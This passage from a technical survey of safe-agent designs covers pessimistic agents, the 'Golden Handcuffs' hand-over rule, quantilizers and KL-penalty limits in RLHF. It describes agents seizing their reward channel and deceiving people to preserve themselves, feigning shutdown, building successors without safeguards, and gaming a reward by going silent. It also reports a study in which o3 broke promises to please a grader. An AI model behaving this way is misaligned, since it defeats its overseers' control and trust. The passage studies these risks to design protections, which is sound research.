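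This example is harmless, but in a dangerous setting an agent might create a situation in which an ordinary human action leads to disaster. Cohen answers that "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause E" is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts. If a program can recognise such actions quickly enough, the theorem covers them. Cohen adds that a program may not be able to do this, even when E itself is easy to recognise. For example, it is much easier to see that a bridge has collapsed than to work out that removing a certain bolt will make it collapse next winter.

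Trusting the mentor therefore means trusting how the mentor behaves in unusual circumstances as well as ordinary ones. Ebtekar and Cohen make a similar point about their 2026 agent, whose guarantees require that the mentors never cause the bad event, even though they take over in whatever situation the agent's earlier actions have created.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a cautious learner that has no mentor to ask for help but can abstain. The learner starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others, and it experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. It generally can't guarantee this for inputs very unlike the familiar ones, so it abstains. The setting is a *bandit* problem, a series of separate decisions in which the learner's choices don't affect which situations come next. Abstaining must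 also be harmless, as it might be for a program that screens medical scans and can leave one unread, but a car on a motorway or an agent halfway through a plan has no such option.

### Pessimism and the reward channel

Pessimism may also weaken the incentive to seize the reward channel. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. As with the magic box and the camera, two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in the other, it depends on which keys somebody presses.

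Suppose the agent gives the keyboard model a weight of 0.8 and the satisfaction model 0.2. Taking over the keyboard has a value of 1 in the keyboard model and 0.05 in the satisfaction model, since the operator would be appalled. Doing good work has a value of 0.7 in both. A standard Bayesian agent uses the weighted average, which is 0.81 for taking over, so it takes over. A pessimistic agent with both models among its top models gives taking over a value of at most 0.05, so it does the good work. Cohen expects this to require a much lower β than a strong guarantee under Theorem 11 that the agent won't kill everyone.

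If this works, it prevents tampering and also removes an incentive to prepare for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering later would give an agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now. An agent that expects to gain little from controlling the keyboard doesn't have this reason to do either.

Cohen and Hutter describe the takeover story as a worrying informal argument and the pessimist story as a reassuring informal argument. In the spirit of pessimism, they say, people should take the worrying argument more seriously and demand more rigour from the reassuring one. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues included risk aversion among five proposed remedies for reward seizure and discussed their biggest concerns about each.

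One weakness is that the satisfaction model has to stay among the top models. Suppose the operator is pleased but hits the wrong key, and the agent can see both the operator's face and the key. The keyboard model predicts the low reward that follows, while the satisfaction model gives it a low probability. After a few such slips, the satisfaction model may have so little weight that the agent ignores it. Theorem 11 offers protection that doesn't rely on this model. If a program can recognise quickly enough when the agent takes control of the keyboard, there is a model identical to the true environment except that rewards stop when this happens. This protection is more rigorous, but it needs the much higher β.

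### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler way to get a similar guarantee. Their agent is like an employee in "golden handcuffs", whose pay and benefits are so good that they won't risk losing them. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue if it sticks to what is familiar, but it still assigns some probability to a very low reward if it tries something new.

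The agent maximises expected value, like AIXI, rather than looking for the worst case. The designers add a single rule that a mentor acts instead whenever the expected value of the agent's best policy is −1 or less. The agent can have several mentors, and it also lets them explore occasionally, but less often as it learns.

A small suspicion can trigger the hand-over because L is so large. Let p be the probability, according to the agent, that every reward from now on will be −L. If that happens, the value is −L. If it doesn't, the value is at most 1. The expected value is therefore at most

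(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1)

This is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, the mentor takes over by the time the believed chance of permanent ruin reaches 0.2%. An agent that otherwise expects a value of only 0.5 hands over to the mentor at about 0.15%.

Smaller suspicions of ruin also affect the agent's choices. Suppose a new plan would have a value of 0.9 if all went well, and a familiar plan has a value of 0.5 with no risk of ruin. With L at 999, the agent prefers the familiar plan if it puts the new plan's chance of ruin above 0.04%.

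Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different kind of risk aversion. It suggests training AIs to choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, so that they would find small payments more attractive than a risky rebellion. Such an AI could still go along with an entirely new plan if it was confident of success, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent is wary of the plan because it is new.

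### Moments that a short program can pick out

The agent never receives a negative reward. Its wariness comes from the universal prior. For every environment and every event that a program can recognise, the prior contains a copy of the environment that turns bad when the event occurs. The shorter the program, the more weight the copy has. Ebtekar and Cohen measure how suspicious a given moment is with a quantity called *stopping complexity*.

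The stopping complexity of a moment in an agent's history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at that moment. A very short program could halt the first time a warning light turns red, so that moment has a low stopping complexity. Most moments have no distinguishing feature, and a program that halts at one of them may have to contain the step number. For a typical step around the millionth, that takes at least about 20 bits.

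A related quantity, the *stopping probability*, is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt exactly at a given moment. It is a sum over all the programs that halt then, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. Since a program can halt only once, the stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to less than 1. This limits the number of suspicious moments. However long the agent lives, fewer than a thousand moments can have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more.

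By Theorem 5, there is a constant C such that whenever the current stopping probability is at least C/(L + 1), the agent's expected value is −1 or less and it hands over to a mentor. When the agent acts for itself, it always chooses an action that keeps the stopping probability below C/(L + 1).

The proof constructs the doomed copies all at once by pairing every program that predicts the agent's history correctly with every program that halts at the current moment. A short, fixed set of instructions joins each pair into a program that makes the first one's predictions until the second one halts, then predicts a reward of −L forever. The universal prior includes all these combinations, so the believed chance that ruin starts now is at least the stopping probability times a constant that depends only on the length of the joining instructions. If the stopping probability is high enough, the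 believed chance reaches 2/(L + 1) and the mentor takes over.

The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. If the agent is acting for itself, its best policy must have an expected value above −1, and so must the history that includes that policy's next action. So that action can't lead to a moment with a high stopping probability.

Corollary 6 turns this into a statement about events. Let K be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether E has happened. Then, for another constant C, if

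L ≥ 2^(K + C)

the agent never causes E until a mentor has caused it. If E is a catastrophe that the mentors would never cause, the agent never causes it either. An event that takes 20 bits to recognise requires an L of about a million, multiplied by 2^C. The constant depends on the programming language in which the prior measures length, so the result doesn't tell designers which number to use for L.

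The protection can extend beyond the first occurrence. The agent can cause an event for the nth time by itself only if n × log²(n + 1) exceeds L / 2^(K + C). If L is a thousand times larger than the minimum, the agent leaves the event to its mentors until it has happened about three dozen times. This seems sensible, because a single success is weak evidence that a dangerous manoeuvre is safe.

Corollary 6 is a stronger guarantee than the old one. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter could promise only that the agent would probably respect a precedent, because the doomed copy might drop out of the top models if the true environment's weight fell. Corollary 6 has no failure probability, because every environment that fits the history has a doomed copy with a fixed share of its weight. The proof doesn't refer to the true environment, so the safety result doesn't need realizability, though the results about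 performance and how often the agent hands over still require it.

The event also no longer has to be quick to recognise, as long as some program can always decide whether it has happened, and it doesn't have to end with the agent acting. For example, if an alarm goes off for the first time, the moment is easy to identify, and a mentor who can shut the agent down takes over at once. However, this version relies on the full universal prior, which no computer can calculate, while the 2020 theorem also works for more limited lists of world-models.

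### Harms too complex to cover

Both designs protect best against events that a short program can recognise. Each extra bit of program length doubles the L that the Golden Handcuffs agent needs and halves the largest 1 − β that the 2020 agent can use. Twenty bits, the figure in the examples above, is less than three characters of ordinary text. A program that detects from a stream of camera images that people are about to die would have to be far longer.

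Raising L until it covers such a program doesn't solve the problem. If the program takes one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, L would have to be more than 10 to the power of 2,466. But a program much shorter than a kilobyte can recognise the event "the step counter has reached 7,304,118", and the same is true of every other step that a real agent could ever reach. An agent with so large an L would therefore treat every step as suspicious and always hand over. The 2020 agent has the same problem if its β is high enough to cover the original event.

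Cohen admitted that it wasn't clear to him how useful the earlier agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. Shah has the same doubt. A method that doesn't account for what people value has to treat harmless novelty and disaster alike, so it may not be able to rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent with enough to do. A later section discusses how much is lost when an agent avoids harmless novelty.

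A complicated catastrophe would often involve simpler things that had never happened before, such as the agent's first use of an administrator's password or its first attempt to contact a laboratory. The agent only has to stop at one of them to prevent the catastrophe. The designs are therefore more useful against sudden takeovers by unfamiliar means than the length of a complete definition of "catastrophe" would suggest. They are less useful against harm made up entirely of familiar steps. An agent that sends emails and moves money every day could ruin a company without doing anything that a short program would identify as new.

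### Successors without the safeguard

The final problem Ebtekar and Cohen describe with their design is that the agent might build another agent. The new agent might not have the golden handcuffs, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the new one.

The original agent chooses its actions as if no mentor would ever override it, so in its calculations the hand-over rule neither helps nor hurts. If a second program would help it earn more reward, it has no reason to give that program the rule, even if it has no wish to escape its mentors. The 2020 agent also plans as if it would never defer, and could leave out the safeguard in the same way.

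Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with an older proposal for making an agent accept being switched off. In that proposal, the agent acts only while a shutdown signal is off and plans as if the signal would always stay off, so it has no reason to guard the button. But it may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It might then act as if it were off when someone presses the button. Doing so could lose it reward, so it might try to gain power over the operators to remove that risk. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because the hand-over depends on the agent's own estimate of value, so no one else has to notice a problem and press a button. After the hand-over, a mentor can redirect the agent or shut it down. These protections don't extend to a successor agent that lacks the hand-over rule.

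Corollary 6 could keep an agent that never writes or runs software from building a successor, because the mentors could avoid causing that event and the agent's first attempt to write or run software would be easy to pick out. But an agent whose job is writing software constantly starts new programs with its mentors' approval, and some of them learn and make decisions. A rule that distinguishes these programs from a dangerous successor may be too long for any practical L to cover. Ebtekar and Cohen leave mechanisms for preventing unsafe successors to future work.

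## Maximising reward while staying close to human behaviour

In the third design, the agent pursues reward, but only through behaviour that a human-like base policy might also have produced. Developers have trained language models under a version of this rule for years, so they have more practical experience with it than with the other two designs.

### Quantilizers

The simplest version is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions its base policy might take by expected reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities within that group. If q is 0.1, for example, it picks from the best 10%. When q is 1 it is the same as the base policy, and as q shrinks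 towards 0 it approaches an agent that always takes the best action the base policy could ever take.

Compared with the base policy, a q-quantilizer is 1/q times as likely to take each action in the top fraction, and it never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's, even if the designers don't know which actions are dangerous. Suppose a person's ordinary way of working has a one-in-a-million chance of causing £1 billion of damage, an expected harm of £1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer based on that person has an expected harm of at most £10,000.

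Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more reward with the same protection. If any action could be harmful, the designers have to cap each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. They get the most reward within that limit by putting all the probability on the highest-ranked actions, each at its cap.

A quantilizer may also avoid building an unsafe successor, the problem that Ebtekar and Cohen left open for their agent. MIRI points out that handing a task to a reward-maximiser might be a very effective plan, but a quantilizer will hardly ever do it if the base policy hardly ever would. This protection is weaker if the base policy imitates a programmer who launches optimisation software every day.

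Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions. Applying q = 0.1 separately to ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. The designers could apply q once to a plan for the whole task, but the agent then has to choose among complete plans. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions have very high stakes. A surgeon's work may do great harm in some cases and even greater good in others. If the reward doesn't measure the good properly, a quantilizer might multiply the harm by ten without multiplying the good.

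Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, made this condition precise by splitting the designers' true goal into the reward the agent is given and a hidden part that only the human demonstrations reflect. If the hidden part is never positive and the demonstrators lose k to it on average, a quantilizer loses at most k/q on average. If the hidden part can be positive without limit, the guarantee fails, because the quantilizer may discard the actions that had the hidden benefits.

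Carey also tried the method in three simulations with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward fell over. The quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agent in all three simulations. However, only the 0.01-quantilizer in the hopping task did much better than plain imitation, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey trained the quantilizers on samples of human play, so they only approximated the ideal rule.

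### From quantilizers to KL penalties

Most practical systems limit the agent with a KL penalty instead. The KL divergence of an agent from its base policy is the average, over what the agent does, of

ln(agent's probability / base policy's probability)

For a quantilizer this ratio is always 1/q, so its divergence is ln(1/q). A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of 2.3 nats from its base policy. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million. A limit on divergence that sounds small can allow very strict selection among the things a person might do.

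A KL budget is also looser than the matching quantilizer, because it limits only the average logarithm of the probability ratio between the agent and the base policy, not the ratio for each action. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy, a quantilizer with q at 1 in 22,000 can raise that chance to at most about 0.002%, while an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can raise it to about 52%. A finite KL budget does completely rule out anything the base policy would never do, because doing it would make the divergence infinite.

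Language model developers use this method in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The base policy is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies each action's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. No action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely, which for β = 0.1 is again about 22,000. Over a long task, the rewards can add up while β stays the same, so the penalty may hold the agent back much less.

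### Why a learned base policy gives way

So far, the base policy has stood for the person's real behaviour. In practice, designers have to use an imitator that only predicts that behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, first posted in October 2024, Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, found that an agent can stay close to an ideal Bayesian imitator while behaving completely differently from the person.

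One problem is that KL divergence does not obey the *triangle inequality*, which implies that two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Imagine a button that a certain person never presses. The imitator can't rule out a press and gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator, which training makes small, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the person, which safety depends on, is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

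An agent that wants to press the button can go further. Pressing it every time costs only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

Theorem 1 shows that an ideal imitator leaves such openings everywhere. The imitator here starts with the universal prior over mentor models and learns from human actions by Bayes' rule. Let U be the function that scores the agent's history, such as the sum of its rewards. Let E be an unprecedented event that has just happened, and let v be any value below the best achievable. Then there is a policy with a value above v whose divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining task, is at most

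[K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d] × ln 2

K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, ξ is the probability the agent's beliefs gave to its history so far, and d is a small constant. (The paper states a limit about twice as high, but its proof gives this one.) The formula has no term for how safe the human's behaviour is.

The proof gives every mentor model a twin, much like the doomed copies in the pessimistic designs. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts that the human will act to maximise U. Its program has to contain a test for E, a definition of U and a search for a good enough policy. If these add Δ bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's, and data from before E does not change that ratio. When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the human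 acting to maximise U. An agent that does so has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

In the pessimistic designs, such leftover possibilities make the agent careful. Here, they lower the price of misbehaving.

The total may be surprisingly small. If Δ is 100 bits, the total is at most 69 nats over the rest of the agent's life. Spread over a million decisions, it averages about 0.00007 nats per decision. A developer who looked only at the average would think the agent was behaving almost exactly like its base policy.

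Cohen and colleagues found the K(v × ξ) term the hardest to interpret. The search uses the number v × ξ to test whether a policy is good enough. They note that v can be adjusted to make the product a simple number, though this sacrifices some reward. A rough calculation suggests that this works well. The program can store the first few binary digits of the product and the position where they start. Seven digits bring v within about 1% of the best value. Storing the position takes roughly 50 bits, even if the agent's past observations contained a trillion bits of surprise.

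The event can happen at any time. Until something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can behave like the base policy, which uses none of its budget for deviating from that policy. More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that are unprecedented. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the time is now step T". However long the agent has existed, some later step has a number with a very short description, such as a large power of ten.

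Proposition 2 doesn't specify when such a step will arrive, and it could come long after the agent's task has ended. Cohen and colleagues rely more on the real world to provide novelty. They point out that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as the argument about seizing the reward implies. Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that taking control of the reward is the only way to keep it near its maximum forever, and they assume an agent capable enough to recognise this. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how much divergence from human behaviour near-maximal reward requires, so it can show that a given divergence budget is too large but not that a smaller one is safe.

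Changing the measure of distance can make matters worse. *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 1%, an agent can move 1% of its probability to any plan, including one that the human would never follow. Theorem 2 shows that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest value become more likely than under the base policy, even if the base policy copies the human perfectly. If those are the actions the designers fear, all the probability the agent moves goes to them.

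### The teacher who says nothing

The theorem is about an imitator that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was close to the state of the art at the time but is far weaker than the models of 2026. One copy played a student, and the agent, which had the same model as its base policy, played a teacher. The agent's reward was another program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. A conversation ended after 256 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes.

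The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had earned much less reward than the others.

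With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, and the rating program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used little, because the base model now predicted that the pattern would continue. The agent also used some of its budget on a single switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could not force complete silence, but it used nearly all of its budget trying.

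GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. The base model's teaching was more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's in 96% of comparisons.

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total budget, the average divergence per token fell. But the teacher's empty messages were about as common as before for the 10-nat agents and more common for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

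They also argue that the agent had moved further from real human behaviour than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that so many real conversations have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. This is a reasonable guess about the training data, though nobody counted. The experiment also can't show how much of the problem came from the imitator and how much from the budget, since no agent was trained to stay within 10 nats of a real teacher. Even that agent could have taught in very unusual ways.

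The silence did not depend on an unprecedented event, and it did little harm. It also does not support the argument's claim that plans for getting near-maximal reward are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. The experiment does support the idea that an agent can, for a small penalty, push a predictive model into simple behaviour that the model would seldom produce by itself.

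Other learned base policies have the opposite problem of being too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn from recorded movements. Their neural networks became more certain in situations far from the recordings, where their predictions were often bad. The KL penalty then became very large whenever the robot departed from those predictions, which made training slow and unstable. Base policies whose uncertainty grew with distance from the recordings worked much better. An ideal Bayesian imitator would also be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, but a reward-seeking agent can exploit that uncertainty. Good calibration therefore helps the agent learn but doesn't make the penalty safe.

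### Using the pessimistic imitator as the base

Cohen and colleagues' proposed fix is to replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in its top set. An ordinary imitator averages its models, so one strange model can raise the probability of a strange action. Taking the minimum prevents this, because adding a model to the set can never raise an action's probability.

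Theorem 4 shows that while the true mentor policy is in the top set, any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the mentor. This is because the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so the ratio inside the logarithm, and therefore the divergence, is at least as large for the imitator as for the mentor. In the earlier example with three mentor models, the imitator gave action B a probability of 0.1. If the first model was the true one, the mentor's probability was 0.3. An agent that always chose B would then be 1.2 nats from the mentor but 2.3 nats from the imitator, and b limits the divergence from the imitator.

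The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so an agent that always acts cannot match them. In the same example they add up to 0.7, so such an agent diverges from the imitator by at least 0.36 nats at that step, whatever it does. If the models disagree completely, the divergence is infinite. The agent must therefore be able to defer to the mentor, as the imitator does. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

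The repair restores only the protection that a KL budget would give with a perfect copy of the mentor. If the mentor would never do something, the agent won't either. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mentor would do it, a budget of 10 nats still allows the agent to do it with a probability above one half. Designers would therefore need a tight budget as well as a pessimistic base, and nobody has yet found a practical way to build such a base for a language model.

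### When the reward has rare, enormous errors

KL penalties can also fail because of errors in the reward, even with a perfect base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Extreme values are almost unheard of in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as adult heights, but are more common, though still rare, in a *heavy-tailed* one, such as people's wealth.

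If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the base policy, but are no more useful than it is. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving an answer whose reward is a million points too high. An agent that gives such an answer once in a million times gains one point of reward on average, with a divergence of about 0.000013 nats. If errors of a billion points have a chance of one in a billion billion, the agent can gain the same point with hundreds of times less divergence. If the errors are light-tailed, with probabilities that fall exponentially, gaining a point this way takes nearly 1 nat however large the error is.

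Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, usefulness grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. But they doubt that real errors are independent.

They also examined two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They ran an automated search for text with extreme rewards and found none worth exploiting. An agent that gave the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Future rewards could be heavy-tailed, but limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the failure that heavy tails cause. Cohen and colleagues already assume such a range, so they identified a separate problem.

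A *chi-squared* penalty defends better than a KL penalty against both rare errors and rare actions. It uses the average of the probability ratio minus 1, whereas KL divergence uses the average of the ratio's logarithm. For a quantilizer with q at 1 in 22,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. An agent with that budget could raise the chance of a one-in-a-billion event to about 0.5%, compared with 52% under the corresponding KL budget.

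Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors when it learns from a fixed set of human preferences. They changed one line of a popular training method to use a chi-squared penalty instead, and showed that the new version has a guarantee the old one lacks. They describe it as a form of pessimism because it discourages the model from relying on answers it has little data about.

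*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose that, on the base policy's behaviour, the reward has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r with the designers' true goal. The part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the true goal then has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²). An agent whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy is c can gain at most σ√(1 − r²)√c from that part. If the designers subtract this maximum from the reward, any remaining improvement over the base policy must be an improvement on the true goal. With r at 0.8 and σ at 1, they would subtract 0.6√c.

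Laidlaw and colleagues also measure divergence over the situations the agent gets into, not just its actions. A driver who turns the wheel slightly at the wrong moment has barely changed their actions but may end up in a ditch. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in a language model task, agents trained with this penalty had better true performance than the base policy. Penalties on actions alone were hard to tune in some of these tasks. The distinction matters less for a language model writing by itself, because its situation is just the text so far.

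*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) brings the idea closer to the pessimistic designs. Its agent maximises performance under the worst true goal consistent with the assumed correlation. This again leads to a chi-squared penalty, with a correction that depends on how much reward the agent earns. Across five simulated tasks, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It gives no guarantee for situations the base policy never reaches, because the correlation gives no information about the true goal there.

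A chi-squared penalty would also penalise the switch in Theorem 1 much more heavily. If the imitator gave a reward-maximising plan a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, following the plan would produce a KL divergence of 35 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹⁵. The same penalty would apply to a brilliant, harmless plan that people were equally unlikely to think of. The penalty would still depend on the imitator, which may give a bad plan a much higher probability than the human would.

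### What developers use now

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty. The penalty is still common. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes it as the mainstream approach when the reward comes from human feedback, and according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), most practical implementations use it.

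It is less clear how widely the KL penalty is used in training on mathematics, programming and other tasks that a program can grade. A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the standard version as including a KL penalty towards a fixed base policy. But *Learn from the Gap*, published the same month, reports that many recent projects omit the penalty because GRPO already has *clipping*, which limits how far each update can move the model.

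Clipping compares the model with its previous version rather than with the original base policy, so it can't replace the penalty as a safety measure. If each update could make an action 20% more likely, 55 updates could make it more than 22,000 times as likely. These papers describe research practice and don't show what the largest developers do with their best models.

Some researchers are now using other methods to prevent reward exploitation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward. The paper gives theoretical reasons and experimental evidence that the reward is more accurate for these solutions. In several experiments, the method worked better than a KL penalty. The models won more comparisons judged by GPT, were less prone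 to overemphasise format in mathematics problems, and did not learn to fool a language model that graded their answers. The method does not try to keep the model human-like, so it provides no result like Theorem 4 for cases where an agent finds a dangerous way to earn an accurate reward.

The July 2026 study of reward-seeking by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests why distance from the base policy matters. Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of o3 from successive stages of the run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the study's invented documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents said the reverse. For an early version, the figures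 were 40% and 24%.

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same difference appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports. Across 14 programming tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in harmless matters such as quotation marks, though this trend was weaker and less consistent on some tests. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less.

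Højmark and colleagues found that a model can become more responsive to its grader as training continues. They compared stages of a single run rather than runs with and without a KL penalty, so their result doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the change. A limit on each update would not stop such a change from building up over a long run.

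## Whether an imitator of humans could still be dangerous

The simple argument for imitation assumes that an advanced imitator will behave like a human. Most of the sceptics' stories describe something inside the imitator that behaves like a human only while this suits it. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct six arguments of this kind and reject them all. They note that Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build, and that Branwen offered his story only as plausible enough to discuss.

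### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky first made his argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) about a different proposal, an *oracle*, which is a superintelligent system that only answers questions. He argued that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think", though people often suggested it would need none. It has to plan how to gather knowledge and pick one answer out of all the possible responses. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but only because they don't notice the work their highly optimised brain is doing.

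Yudkowsky found any optimisation this powerful frightening. Natural selection optimised humans only for making copies of themselves, yet they developed drives of their own and have changed much of the Earth's land. He said that building a safe oracle would be a hard problem in itself, not that it was impossible.

In a 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky extended the point to imitators. He argued that a system that can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out what actions would achieve a goal) has "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning" somewhere inside it.

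Cohen and Hutter treat these as two arguments. In their reconstruction of the 2008 argument, an imitator must sometimes decide what to pay attention to in order to predict a person well. The part of it that makes these decisions, which can be called the planner, aims for an accurate prediction. Control over the world's resources would help with most goals, so the planner tries to get it.

Their reply is about what the planner would believe. Suppose it is deciding whether to spend computation next on a person's grammar or on their mood. The only effect it could detect from past choices like this was a better or worse prediction. Two models fit that experience. In the narrow model, the planner's choices affect only the current computation. In the wide model, they also change the state of a machine on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Both models may include a detailed picture of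 the Earth, which the planner needs to predict people. But the wide model also needs rules for how the planner's choices alter that picture, so it is more complex. A planner that prefers simple explanations will therefore adopt the narrow model and will not consider seizing anything.

The wide model has to specify which part of which machine counts as the planner's choice, and this makes it longer. A good picture of the Earth already includes the computer that the planner runs on, but Cohen and Hutter argue that it includes only what the computer actually does. To compare its options, the planner must also know what would happen if the computer did something else.

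Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2008 essay that no computation is physically isolated from the world. A spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by about the width of a neutron, and one reader recalled that programmers could make the large drives of earlier decades inch across the floor. Cohen and Hutter accept that such side effects are possible, but argue that until the planner had exploited one, it would have no evidence that its choices affect the outside world and no reason to look for a way. This seems right, because the planner learns nothing from a drive's movement unless the movement changes what the planner later observes.

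The reply is strongest for a predictor that makes one prediction and then starts afresh. An imitator that acts can learn that its outputs have effects, because if it sends an email, it soon sees the answer. Its safety then depends less on the planner's ignorance and more on how short-sighted the planner's goal is. A planner that aims only to get the current prediction right has no reason to influence what happens later, but one that aims to be accurate over many years might try to make people easier to predict. Training on recordings doesn't reward such attempts, because the imitator's outputs don't affect which recording comes next.

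Cohen and Hutter dispute the 2023 argument, observing that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. The routine produces a list of keystrokes in the memory of the computer running it. No computers get made unless something then types those keys. The routine would be dangerous if its possible actions were writing values into that same memory, but simulating a human planner doesn't require this.

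That answers the worry about a routine that pursues its own ends. But an imitator that acts does type the keys, so if it predicts that the person would order the components, it orders them. It carries out a human's plan, so it is about as dangerous as that human's plans would be. Yudkowsky's remark matters more if developers later train the imitator with rewards, because the imitator will already contain planning machinery that the new training can put to other uses.

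### Simulated beings who want to be believed

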